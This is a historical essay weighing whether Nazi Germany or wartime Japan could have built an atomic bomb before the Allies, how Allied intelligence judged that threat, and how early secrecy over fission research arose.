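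The comparison of stocks is partly circular. Germany had little uranium metal and heavy water because its government had not asked for more. Popp and de Klerk report that 370 tons of uranium oxide went from Belgium to Germany during the war and that the Uranium Project used none of it. That oxide contained more than 300 tons of uranium, enough for three or four bombs at Hanford's rate of use. German industry could also have produced heavy water. According to Waltham, the American government paid $2.8 million for a heavy-water plant in Canada, and Harteck and the chemist Klaus Clusius proposed a plant in Germany at the end of 1941, but Army Ordnance thought Norwegian supplies were cheaper. Popp and colleagues say that production would have had to rise dramatically, but Germany's wartime output is only a loose guide to what it could have produced.

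Graphite might have been another way around the shortage. In 2026 Popp and colleagues defended the German decision to reject it, on the grounds that German graphite was less pure than American. But according to Waltham, the physicists who tested it had worked out how to refine it further, and Army Ordnance refused to pay for a trial. Popp and de Klerk had earlier cited a 1947 exchange with the manufacturer, Siemens, according to which purer graphite would have been no problem. A crash programme would probably have obtained some. But a graphite reactor would have needed hundreds of tons of it and far more uranium, and would have been harder to hide underground.

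Popp and colleagues also assume that Germans could not have worked faster than the Allies. This is reasonable but not certain, because the Allies began slowly. Reed puts American fission research contracts at only about $300,000 between autumn 1940 and Pearl Harbor. A determined government could have finished that early research sooner.

The later stages would have been much harder to shorten. The United States went from its first chain reaction to its first bomb test in 31 months. The Soviet Union took 32, from December 1946 to August 1949, even though it had stolen an American reactor design. At that pace, a German bomb in June 1944 required a chain reaction by November 1941, and a bomb at the end of 1944 required one by May 1942. A reactor using Norwegian heavy water could not have been ready by either date. Harteck's dry-ice experiment might have produced a chain reaction in time if he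 had received enough uranium oxide, and this is the best argument that Germany could have built a bomb. A dry-ice reactor would have been useless for making plutonium, but so was Fermi's reactor in Chicago, which started the American 31 months.

The first American test came in July 1945, 61 months after the June 1940 paper. Germany would have had 48 months, so it would have needed to beat the Allies by more than a year. It would also have needed several bombs by then instead of one, and to avoid setbacks like the one at Hanford, where xenon, a neutron-absorbing fission product, shut down the first reactor soon after it started. That reactor did not reach full power until February 1945.

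Popp and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether Germany could have built a bomb. They write in the abstract that a few plutonium bombs "might have been possible", describe the chance of success as very low in the discussion, and end by saying there is "absolutely no credibility to the concept of 'Hitler's Atomic Bomb'". The last statement is compatible with the others if it refers only to the project Germany actually had, which was never going to produce a weapon. It is too strong as a verdict on what Germany could have done from 1940, because their own analysis leaves a small chance of success. The evidence supports the conclusion that a German bomb would have been very unlikely, even with an early start.

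### What would Allied restraint have changed?

The argument that restricting research would have helped Germany depends both on Germany being able to build a bomb and on American and British restraint making a German bomb more likely, or at least making Germany the first to build one.

Allied restraint would hardly have changed the decisions of 1942, because the men who made them were not reacting to the Manhattan Project. Popp and colleagues note that German intelligence apparently knew nothing of the enormous construction at Oak Ridge. Popp and de Klerk infer from the Farm Hall recordings that the German physicists believed they were well ahead of the rest of the world until Hiroshima. Learning of the American programme would more likely have encouraged German leaders to pursue a bomb than deterred them.

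The influence historians can trace is the German project's effect on the American one. Walker argues that without the German project, and credible reports of it, it is hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon.

Restraint could still have affected Germany indirectly. The Allies raided the Norwegian heavy-water plant because they took atomic weapons seriously, and a government with no interest in them might have left it alone. But a state can choose not to build a bomb and still destroy a rival's supplies. Restraint would also have freed $2 billion for other uses. Heisenberg claimed after the war that the Americans would have beaten Germany sooner if they had put the effort into aeroplanes and tanks. He had an interest in saying so, and the sum was less than 1% of American war spending, so spending it elsewhere would have had only a small effect.

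Germany surrendered before the first American test, so the Allies defeated it without atomic weapons. The war in Europe would have ended at about the same time without the Manhattan Project, with German physicists still unable to sustain a chain reaction.

None of this was fixed in advance, however. The German army might have decided differently in 1940. Karl Becker, the general who ran Army Ordnance when the war began, had trained as a chemist and also headed the Reich Research Council. He died by suicide in April 1940 during a dispute over ammunition shortages, two months before the paper that pointed to plutonium, and Leeb, who had no scientific background, replaced him. Nobody knows what Becker intended for the uranium work, but he might have pushed it harder. The war might also have lasted longer if the Normandy landings had failed or the Soviet Union had made peace.

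Taken separately, these replies are weaker than they look. Suppose Becker had lived, and Germany had started in 1940 and finished a bomb by the end of 1944. Germany would then have been first even with the Allies racing, because the Manhattan Project had no bomb until July 1945. An Allied programme would still have been useful for retaliation and for learning which German plants to bomb. But American restraint could have decided who was first only if the German bomb came after July 1945, and by then there was no German government left to build one.

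The argument that restrictions would have let Germany build the bomb first therefore requires both a crash programme that began in 1940 and ran late, and a Germany still fighting in 1946. Hitler could then have had a bomb when America did not. If only the length of the war had changed, the danger would have been much more distant. With the project Germany really had, Hitler would have had to hold out until late 1947, 31 months after the failed experiment at Haigerloch.

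## Could Japan have built one first?

Japan had skilled nuclear physicists and two military projects researching an atomic bomb. The army's project, Ni-Go, was based in Tokyo, and the navy's, F-Go, was in Kyoto. The two services disliked each other and kept their projects apart for most of the war. Neither project produced a useful amount of enriched uranium, so the argument that Japan could have built the bomb first depends on what a much larger effort might have achieved.

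Japan did start with one advantage over Germany, a cyclotron. The physicist Yoshio Nishina built it in 1936 or 1937 at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo, and it was the first outside the United States. Not having one held back German work on plutonium, but neither Japanese project tried to make plutonium.

Nishina was also in no hurry to interest the government in a bomb, as the historian Serhii Plokhy recounts in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In the early summer of 1940, Nishina happened to share a train with Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, who ran a technical research institute for the army's air arm, and they talked about fission. Yasuda asked one of his officers, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, for a report. In October, Suzuki delivered twenty pages arguing that Japan could find enough uranium at home and overseas. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science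 & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), Suzuki already saw uranium supply as a crucial problem.

Yasuda circulated the report within the government without making it secret. He did nothing more until April 1941, when he asked for a study of whether a chain reaction was feasible, and Nishina got the job. Japan had no refugee scientists like those who alarmed Washington, and Plokhy writes that its government saw no threat from an enemy bomb.

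### The naval study of 1942–43

The navy first became interested in fission as a way to power ships. Captain Yoji Ito of the Navy Technical Research Institute started a study in January 1942 and brought together a committee of experts, chaired by Nishina, that met between July 1942 and March 1943. The experts concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. They thought Japan would need ten years. The committee then disbanded, and Ito turned to radar.

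The experts were right about Germany and badly wrong about the United States, which tested a bomb 28 months after their last meeting. Their estimate for Japan implied a bomb in 1953. Even if Japan had needed only half that time, it would have finished in 1948, more than two years after it surrendered.

The study also bears on the first premise of the restriction argument, that Japan was trying to get the weapon. These men suspected that the Americans were already working on one and still did not recommend a race. If the United States had held back, they would have had less reason for suspicion, and their ten-year estimate would have been the same.

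### The army's experiments

The army made Ni-Go an official project in May 1943, two months after the naval committee gave up, according to the historian Walter Grunden in the Journal for the Liberal Arts and Sciences (2016). Nishina was again in charge. His laboratory had more than 100 researchers by 1941, a figure that covers the whole laboratory, not just the bomb work.

Nishina's group tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, which Harteck's group in Germany had given up in autumn 1941. Germany and Japan shared little or nothing about their nuclear work, so Nishina's group probably did not know this. By spring 1944 the Japanese group was short of uranium hexafluoride gas. In February 1945 the physicists used the cyclotron to test a small sample from their separation tube, and the result indicated that the sample was not uranium-235. An Allied air raid destroyed the apparatus in April.

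The best surviving evidence of what the army wanted is a set of notes from four meetings that Nishina held with army officers in 1943 and 1944. Nishina gave the notes to the chemist Paul Kuroda, who took them to the United States in 1949. They came back to Japan in 2002, and Rider, Hehl and Injerd (2017) translated them in *The "Kuroda Papers"*. The notes mainly cover making uranium hexafluoride and separating it in the tube, and contain no weapon design.

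Rider and colleagues nevertheless think that historians have underrated the Japanese programme, and that the army and navy merged several larger efforts in July 1943. Their description of the notes gives this little support, since all the drawings concern the gas and the tube, and the notes list no naval officer at any meeting. However, the notes cover only four meetings, so they cannot rule out work elsewhere. Kuroda also reportedly altered them in front of his students, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any detail.

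Nishina badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. In July 1943 he told his army contact, Major General Nobuuji, that it would take 10 kilograms of uranium-235 of at least 50% purity, according to Fred Vogels's online chronology of the war. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, around 80% of it uranium-235. Nobuuji, a chemist who had commanded a poison gas factory, asked, "Why not use 10 kg of a conventional explosive?", and Nishina told him that this was nonsense.

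Nishina also said that he expected the project to succeed and that he needed a large cyclotron to check his figure. Only four months earlier, he had chaired the committee that thought Japan needed ten years. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, some historians suspect that he used the army's interest in weapons to pay for his cyclotrons. Official war work also kept his researchers out of the armed forces. The suspicion seems plausible given Harteck's explanation of his letter to the German War Office, but it does not mean that the enrichment work was a sham, since the group did build the tube and try to run it.

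### The navy's second attempt

A different part of the navy, the Bureau of Ships, started its own project around autumn 1942 under Bunsaku Arakatsu, a physics professor at Kyoto Imperial University who had studied in Europe, including with Einstein. His group included Hideki Yukawa, who later won Japan's first Nobel Prize. Arakatsu initially received less than $80,000. The Manhattan Project cost about 25,000 times as much, and even the small German project cost at least 25 times as much.

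Arakatsu planned to enrich uranium in centrifuges. He designed one to spin at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the surviving blueprints at Kyoto include one for a machine due for completion in August 1945. His group had not finished a working centrifuge when the war ended. The army and navy eventually agreed to work together, but the F-Go leaders held their only joint meeting on 21 July 1945, five days after the first American test.

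### Uranium and the submarine

Both Japanese projects were short of uranium. Search parties went as far as Mongolia and Burma but found no useful ore. Germany, by contrast, had Belgian uranium oxide that its physicists never used.

Japan asked Germany for help. In spring 1945 the German submarine U-234 set out for Japan with 560 kilograms of uranium oxide. Germany surrendered while the submarine was at sea, and the crew gave themselves up to the US Navy in the Atlantic.

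That cargo could not have made a bomb. The oxide held about 475 kilograms of uranium, including about 3.4 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a fifteenth of the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. Even Nishina's figure of 10 kilograms at 50% purity would have required 5 kilograms of uranium-235. Japan also had no way to enrich the uranium, because the April raid had destroyed the Tokyo tube and the Kyoto centrifuges did not exist. The oxide may not have been meant for a bomb, since it can also serve as a catalyst in making synthetic fuel. History News Network reports that some writers think the Americans put the captured uranium into their own bombs, but it could have supplied at most about 7% of the uranium-235 dropped on Hiroshima.

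If Japan had made a serious attempt, it would have needed about seven tons of natural uranium to make one Hiroshima bomb in a perfectly efficient enrichment plant, and considerably more in a real one. A plutonium bomb would have taken about 80 tons. A more determined search might have found ore, since North Korea later mined uranium near Hungnam, a port in Korea, which Japan ruled at the time. But Japan would then have had to mine and refine it, build something on the scale of Oak Ridge and protect the plant from American bombers.

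In *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, an unnamed Japanese physicist who was a student during the war is much more optimistic, saying that Japan could have developed the bomb in a year with 100 times the research effort. A hundred times Arakatsu's first grant would have been less than $8 million, or 0.4% of what the Manhattan Project cost. The claim also leaves out the ore and the factories, which no amount of laboratory work would have replaced.

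Japan had heavy water, a by-product of the chemical plants at Hungnam, but it never had the uranium to use with it. The second premise of the restriction argument, that the rival could have built a bomb in time, therefore fails more clearly for Japan than for Germany.

### The Hungnam story

Some people believe that Japan did build a bomb. On 3 October 1946 the *Atlanta Constitution* published an article by the journalist David Snell claiming that Japan had tested an atomic device on 11 August 1945. In Snell's account, American raids on Tokyo had driven the project to northern Korea, where scientists assembled the bomb in a cave. They shipped it from Hungnam to an island about twenty miles away and set it off at dawn, producing a fireball more than 1,000 yards across. Soviet troops then captured some of the scientists and took them to Moscow.

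The story began to lose credibility the next day. Snell's source was a Japanese counter-intelligence officer, and the newspaper's follow-up article reported that he had heard about the explosion from people he trusted and had not seen it himself. The American Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, said he was certain the story was untrue. Nishina called it "a complete lie". He had an obvious interest in denying it, but Harry Kelly, the American physicist who dealt with Japan's scientists for the occupation authorities, also found nothing to support it.

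Robert Wilcox revived the claim in *Japan's Secret War* (1985). His best evidence was that Hungnam had large chemical plants and hydroelectric power nearby, both of which a bomb project would have needed. Yet he conceded that there was not enough evidence to believe the Japanese had made a bomb. Robert Furman, an American intelligence officer who joined the postwar mission to Japan, reasoned that any real project would have had to be on the scale of Oak Ridge, and the mission found nothing like it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, there is no hard evidence of atomic bomb research or production in Korea.

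Grunden, who has written for years about Snell's story of a Japanese bomb test, treats it as a conspiracy theory. He argues that a government desperate enough to send pilots on suicide missions would not have wasted its only bomb on a test. This is reasonable but not decisive, since the Americans also tested their plutonium design before using it. A better objection is that Snell's account requires tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium or several kilograms of plutonium, and nobody has found a plant that could have made either.

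Grunden adds that journalists and independent researchers, not academics, have kept the story alive. He thinks part of its appeal is that it eases American guilt about Hiroshima. In a similar episode in 1978, the journal *Science* ran an article accusing Japanese scientists of hiding their wartime research. Historians replied that accounts of the research had been in print in Japan since the 1950s.

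If Snell had been right, Japan would still have come second, 26 days after the first American test. With no American programme, the explosion would have been the world's first. It would also have used up Japan's only known bomb two days after the Soviet army invaded Manchuria.

### Did the Allies fear a Japanese bomb?

Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, made no serious effort during the war to find out about Japan's atomic research. In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025), he wrote that Japan could not possibly have had enough uranium and that the industrial effort was beyond it. American physicists who knew their Japanese colleagues also thought Japan had too few physicists to build a bomb. Groves added that getting information out of Japan would have been extremely difficult.

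Groves wrote this in a memoir, when he already knew the outcome. Still, it contrasts sharply with his rule of assuming the worst about Germany, since he had no firm knowledge about Japan either. He treated the two countries differently because Japan's shortage of uranium and industry seemed enough to rule out a bomb without any spying.

The scientists thought the same. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in December 1944, told Arjun Makhijani, "We never worried that the Japanese would have the bomb" (Makhijani, *"Always" the target?*, 1995).

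American officials discussed Japan early on as a target. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the Manhattan Project, talked about where to use the first bomb. The general view was that it should be dropped on a Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If it failed to go off there, it would sink in deep water, and according to the minutes the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Makhijani admits that the evidence from this period is fragmentary, and the discussion was speculative because the bomb was more than two years away. But the committee was more worried about German physicists than Japanese ones.

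The US government showed more concern about Japanese nuclear research after the war than during it. In October 1945 the occupation authorities allowed Nishina to use his cyclotrons for biological and medical research. A month later the Secretary of War ordered the destruction of every cyclotron in Japan, and American soldiers took apart the RIKEN machines and dumped them in Tokyo Bay.

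## Was it reasonable to believe in a race, and when did the evidence change?

Nobody in London or Washington could read the German army's files during the war. A defender of the restriction argument can therefore accept that Germany never made an industrial effort to build a bomb and still say the Allies were right to race, because they had to act on what they knew. This is a good reply for 1940, but it no longer explains the Allies' actions by the end of 1944.

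### What the refugee scientists knew

Hahn and Strassmann published their discovery of fission openly, so physicists everywhere knew that Germany had the same starting point as everyone else. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed the uses of nuclear energy, including weapons, in a journal also available in Britain and the United States. He returned to the subject that August in a German newspaper, as Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence.

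Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, drafted the warning to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain to be achieved in the immediate future. He thought that bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain", and that they might be too heavy for aircraft, so he imagined a boat carrying one into a port. He reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium.

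Einstein asked Roosevelt for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and more money for experiments. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb, and he did not ask for an American one. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the government's first grant was $6,000.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made a much stronger case in March 1940. Most physicists had been thinking about slow neutrons, which take about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. In that time the uranium would heat up, expand and stop reacting, after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. Frisch and Peierls proposed using nearly pure uranium-235, in which they expected fast neutrons to cause fission at almost every collision. A fast neutron would travel the 2.6 centimetres between collisions in about 2.6 billionths of a second, so the reaction would release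 much of its energy before the metal flew apart.

They calculated that a sphere would explode if its radius was more than 0.8 times the distance between collisions, or 2.1 centimetres. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, it would have a mass of (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15, or about 600 grams. This was far too low; the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. They had overestimated how readily the nuclei split, so their figure for the distance between collisions was too small. The mass depends on the cube of that distance, so doubling the distance makes the mass eight times larger. They did warn that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their conclusions.

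The low estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed made a German bomb look easy to build and easy to hide. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. The same plant would have needed 21 months to make 64 kilograms. They also thought that a German plant might be too small to attract attention, so the lack of sightings was not reassuring.

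In the non-technical part of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) admitted that they had no information about German work. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, since the theory was in print, but also quite possible that nobody there had thought of it. They argued that no shelter would protect a population and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. Because separating the uranium would take at least several months, they wanted Britain to start production without waiting for proof of a German bomb, even if it never meant to use its own. They doubted that Britain could use the bomb, because it would kill so many civilians.

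Their memorandum went to Sir Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, who had the physicist George Thomson set up a committee. According to ANS's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the committee's summer 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme.

### A rule for deciding

General Groves's rule was to assume the worst about Germany until he had firm knowledge to the contrary. That rule covers only the question of whether the rival is trying. A government also needs to know whether building its own bomb would help. A simple way to put this is that a state should build if

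*p* × *h* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the rival gets a bomb in time to use it, *h* is the harm that would follow, *s* is the share of that harm that building would avert, and *c* is the cost of the work still to be done. The chance that the rival is trying is only one part of *p*. If a rival were certain to have a bomb next month and our own would take three years, *s* would be close to zero, and a crash programme would be a poor answer to the danger.

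To illustrate with invented numbers for 1940, suppose there was a 50% chance that Germany was making an all-out attempt to build a bomb and a 20% chance that such an attempt would succeed before the war ended. Then *p*, the chance of a German bomb, is 10%. Suppose also that the whole Manhattan Project cost 1 unit, that a German bomb would do 100 units of harm (somewhat less than everything the United States spent on the war), and that an Allied bomb would avert half of that harm. The expected benefit of building an Allied bomb is then 0.10 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, five times the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, building one would have been worthwhile as long as *p* was above 2%.

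The value of *s* is the most doubtful part of the rule, because Frisch and Peierls relied on Hitler fearing retaliation. Albert Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler would not have hesitated to use atom bombs against England. Speer's account makes it more likely that Germany would have used a bomb and less likely that an Allied bomb would have deterred it. The rule also leaves out the possibility that news of an Allied programme would prompt Germany to start one, which later worried Groves.

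But nobody had to decide on the whole programme in 1940. The next step was research, which cost so little before Pearl Harbor that even a very small chance of a German bomb justified it.

### The fear at its height

The reports from Germany before 1942 were alarming but thin. Peter Debye, the Dutch former director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, arrived in America in January 1940. He said that the Germans had forced him out of his institute and that nearly everyone who knew about atomic physics now came and went there. In December 1941 the chemist Harold Urey brought back word from British sources that the Germans were making a substance that seemed useful only as a moderator.

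Some of the news was wrong. Szilard reported that a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer had told a friend of his that the Germans had a chain reaction going. In July 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research in Chicago, passed on "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, probably the same story. No German reactor sustained a chain reaction during the war.

American progress also added to the fear. Early in 1942 the Americans lowered their estimate of the critical mass and raised their estimate of the bomb's power from 600 to 2,000 tons of explosive. If a bomb was easier to build than they had thought, it was easier for Germany too. On 22 June Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime science for Roosevelt, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence to support that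 date and was applying an American timetable to Germany, with a head start added. The warning also helped his case for faster work, but he seems to have believed it. Some scientists in Chicago sent their families to the country because they expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on the city at Christmas.

Roosevelt approved the move from research to production on 17 June. Six months later Bush told the government's leaders that "almost no real information is available" about German progress and that Germany might still be six months or a year ahead.

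Houghton calls the fear of 1942 reasonable, which seems right. The Americans knew that Germany had excellent physicists, the Czech uranium mines, the Norwegian heavy-water plant and a strong chemical industry. Under the rule above, not knowing what Germany was doing with them keeps *p* well above 2%, but it does not support Compton's date or the common belief that Germany was ahead.

### What British intelligence saw

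Peierls suggested that British intelligence officers follow Heisenberg's movements, and they replied that they had no record of Heisenberg leaving Britain after a lecture in Cambridge in 1939. Discouraged, Peierls began studying German physics himself. In 1941 and 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, surveyed the German journals. One journal printed the lecture lists of every German university each semester, and Peierls reasoned that the Germans could not fake the lists without people in each town noticing.

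In a recording published by the American Institute of Physics, Peierls recalls that nearly all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A list of physicists and their courses from Britain or the United States would have looked very different. Heisenberg was an exception, and a Leipzig student who would normally have thanked him in a paper had thanked someone else. Peierls concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

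More evidence came in during 1942. The historian Peter Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed*, lists several reports that reached the British that summer:

- Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist in Berlin who spied for Britain, learned at a gathering of physicists in June that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb.
- Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed German journals publishing fission research from 1940 and 1941 that the authorities had held back until early 1942. He inferred that Germany had considered a bomb and given up.
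- Three German physicists visiting the Norwegian heavy-water plant told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb.
- A Norwegian at the plant reported that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them a research institute.

The Rosbaud story depends largely on Arnold Kramish's book *The Griffin* (1986). *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference talk abstract, calls Kramish's revelations "thinly documented", though understandably so for a spy. The inferences that Peierls and Jones drew from published journals do not depend on Rosbaud.

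American scientists read the same journals as the British but thought Germany was publishing the papers to make the Allies believe it had lost interest. The two countries also disagreed about why British intelligence had learned a great deal about Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons but almost nothing about an atomic bomb. Watson regards the absence as revealing, but the Americans thought Germany was guarding its most important project especially closely.

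Who was right depended on whether Germany could have hidden a crash programme. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists and that a thorough search would find it nine times in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%, and a second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to about 1%. But Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, told Groves's intelligence officer, Robert Furman, that the Germans might find a way to enrich uranium in a kitchen sink. If that were possible, finding nothing would not have been evidence against a German programme, however many searches the Americans made.

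That worry was more reasonable in 1940 than in 1943, when the Americans were building Oak Ridge and knew from experience that a bomb project was enormous. Groves had a better reason for caution, because he thought that plutonium would take much less industry and that the Germans would not hesitate to expose prisoners to radiation to save time.

Watson argues that Britain kept its reports from the Americans until the end of 1943, and that sharing them earlier might have prevented the Manhattan Project. The delay is plausible because atomic cooperation between the two countries had broken down, security services dislike revealing their sources, and some officials in London feared that good news would weaken the Allied effort. But sharing the reports earlier probably would not have stopped the project. The Americans had already decided that reassuring German publications were a trick, and Groves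 was not persuaded when he received the British assessment. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

The Americans may also have had a recent reason to doubt the British reports. In December 1943 Niels Bohr, who had escaped from Denmark, spoke to Furman about his 1941 meeting with Heisenberg. Bohr wrote in later letters that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If Bohr told Furman the same thing, the best available witness was contradicting those reports, although his information was more than two years old.

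### Alsos

Groves took over all American atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943. Oppenheimer advised Furman to find out where the leading German scientists were and to test rivers downstream of suspicious plants for radioactivity, because a large reactor would need cooling water. Neither could be done properly from Washington, so John Lansdale, Groves's head of security, proposed sending scientists to follow the advancing Allied armies. This became the Alsos mission, which the army gave a general scientific brief to hide its interest in atomic research.

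In November 1944 Alsos reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had taught at the university under the German occupation. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, studied the papers left there and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Tests of river water supported his conclusion. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

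The table applies the rule again with what the Allies knew after Strasbourg. The numbers are still only illustrative.

| | 1940 | Late 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an all-out German attempt | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that it would succeed before the war ended | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a German bomb (*p*) | 10% | 0.05% |
| Harm, where the whole Manhattan Project costs 1 (*h*) | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the harm that building would avert (*s*) | 50% | 20% |
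| Expected benefit (*p* × *h* × *s*) | 5 | 0.01 |
| Cost still to come (*c*) | 1 | 0.25 |

The share of harm averted is lower in 1944 because the American bomb was still eight months away. Finishing it also cost less, since most of the money had already been spent. These changes roughly cancel out, and the break-even chance of a German bomb falls only from 2% to 1.25%. The answer changes because of the evidence about Germany.

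Someone could defend the late 1944 decision by assuming a much larger harm. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the benefit would be 1, which is more than the remaining cost. But that would value the harm at more than fifty times what the United States spent on the whole war, which would be hard to justify for one or two bombs in the hands of a country that was about to lose. By demanding certainty, Groves treated the harm as practically unlimited, so no evidence short of Germany's surrender could have changed his mind.

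### Why the project went on

American officials were describing the race differently even before Alsos reached Strasbourg. In February 1944 Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the country "had been in a serious race", and Bush added that the Americans were probably now well ahead.

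By then the project had other purposes. In May 1943, American officials had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. The following month, Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. In April 1945, Groves described the purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* as winning the war more quickly, saving American lives and making the country safer afterwards.

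Most of the scientists did not know about these discussions. Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never had any idea that the bomb would be used against Japan. In his 1985 article, quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat explains that he joined to deter Hitler by threatening retaliation, and never imagined using the bomb even against Germany.

Rotblat also described how his reason for working on the bomb disappeared. According to *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat is the only source for this and did not claim to remember the exact words. He also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, and concluded from their difficulty that his fear of the Germans being first was groundless. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project,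 he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets, then conceded that it was worthless. They forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues had given for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the predictions were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but were afraid of harming their careers. He thought that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He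 was writing from memory forty years later, so his proportions are uncertain.

Saving lives in the war against Japan was a serious reason, but it had nothing to do with a race. The other reasons would have applied whatever Germany was doing.

The way Groves ran the project also made it difficult to stop. He limited scientists to their own tasks, partly for security and partly to keep them from spending time on other people's responsibilities. He controlled both the bomb project and the intelligence about whether Germany had one. He used that control to find out the truth, and Houghton judges his intelligence effort a success, but nobody outside the project had the job of asking whether the answer should change the plan.

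### Which decisions did the fear justify?

The fear of a German bomb fully justified the research of 1939 to 1941, which cost little and could have led to a deterrent. It also justified moving to production in June 1942, given what the Americans knew. An official with all the British reports would have had a harder decision that summer, but Germany could still have changed its plans, and the war looked likely to last for years.

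Through 1943 the Americans had good reason to keep working on the bomb. From January 1944, when Groves had the British assessment and was calling a German weapon unlikely, fear of a German bomb still justified continuing as insurance while Alsos looked for proof. After the Strasbourg findings, it no longer did. The Allies could still have finished the bomb for the sake of the war with Japan or their position after it, but they would have needed to defend that choice without appealing to a race, because Japan was not competing with them to build one.

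## What did secrecy and denial do to the wartime race?

The third premise of the restriction argument is that a restriction would have bound the Allies but not Germany. The Allies did impose restrictions during the race. Their physicists stopped publishing research on fission, and their governments removed, destroyed or bought up materials that Germany might have used. These measures harmed the Allies little and Germany more, though less than popular accounts suggest.

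### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy before anyone knew how to produce a nuclear chain reaction. He thought of the idea in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

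The discovery of fission made the question urgent. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming that one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group, like the Columbia physicists, was trying to find out whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard said he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

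The Columbia group had the same result by mid-March. As German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold the paper back. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a full proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed although he doubted it would work.

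Joliot refused within a week. His group complained that an American press service had already reported similar work in Washington, but this was a misunderstanding, because the Washington physicists had seen only a harmless side effect of fission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found other reasons. The French disliked secrecy in principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans.

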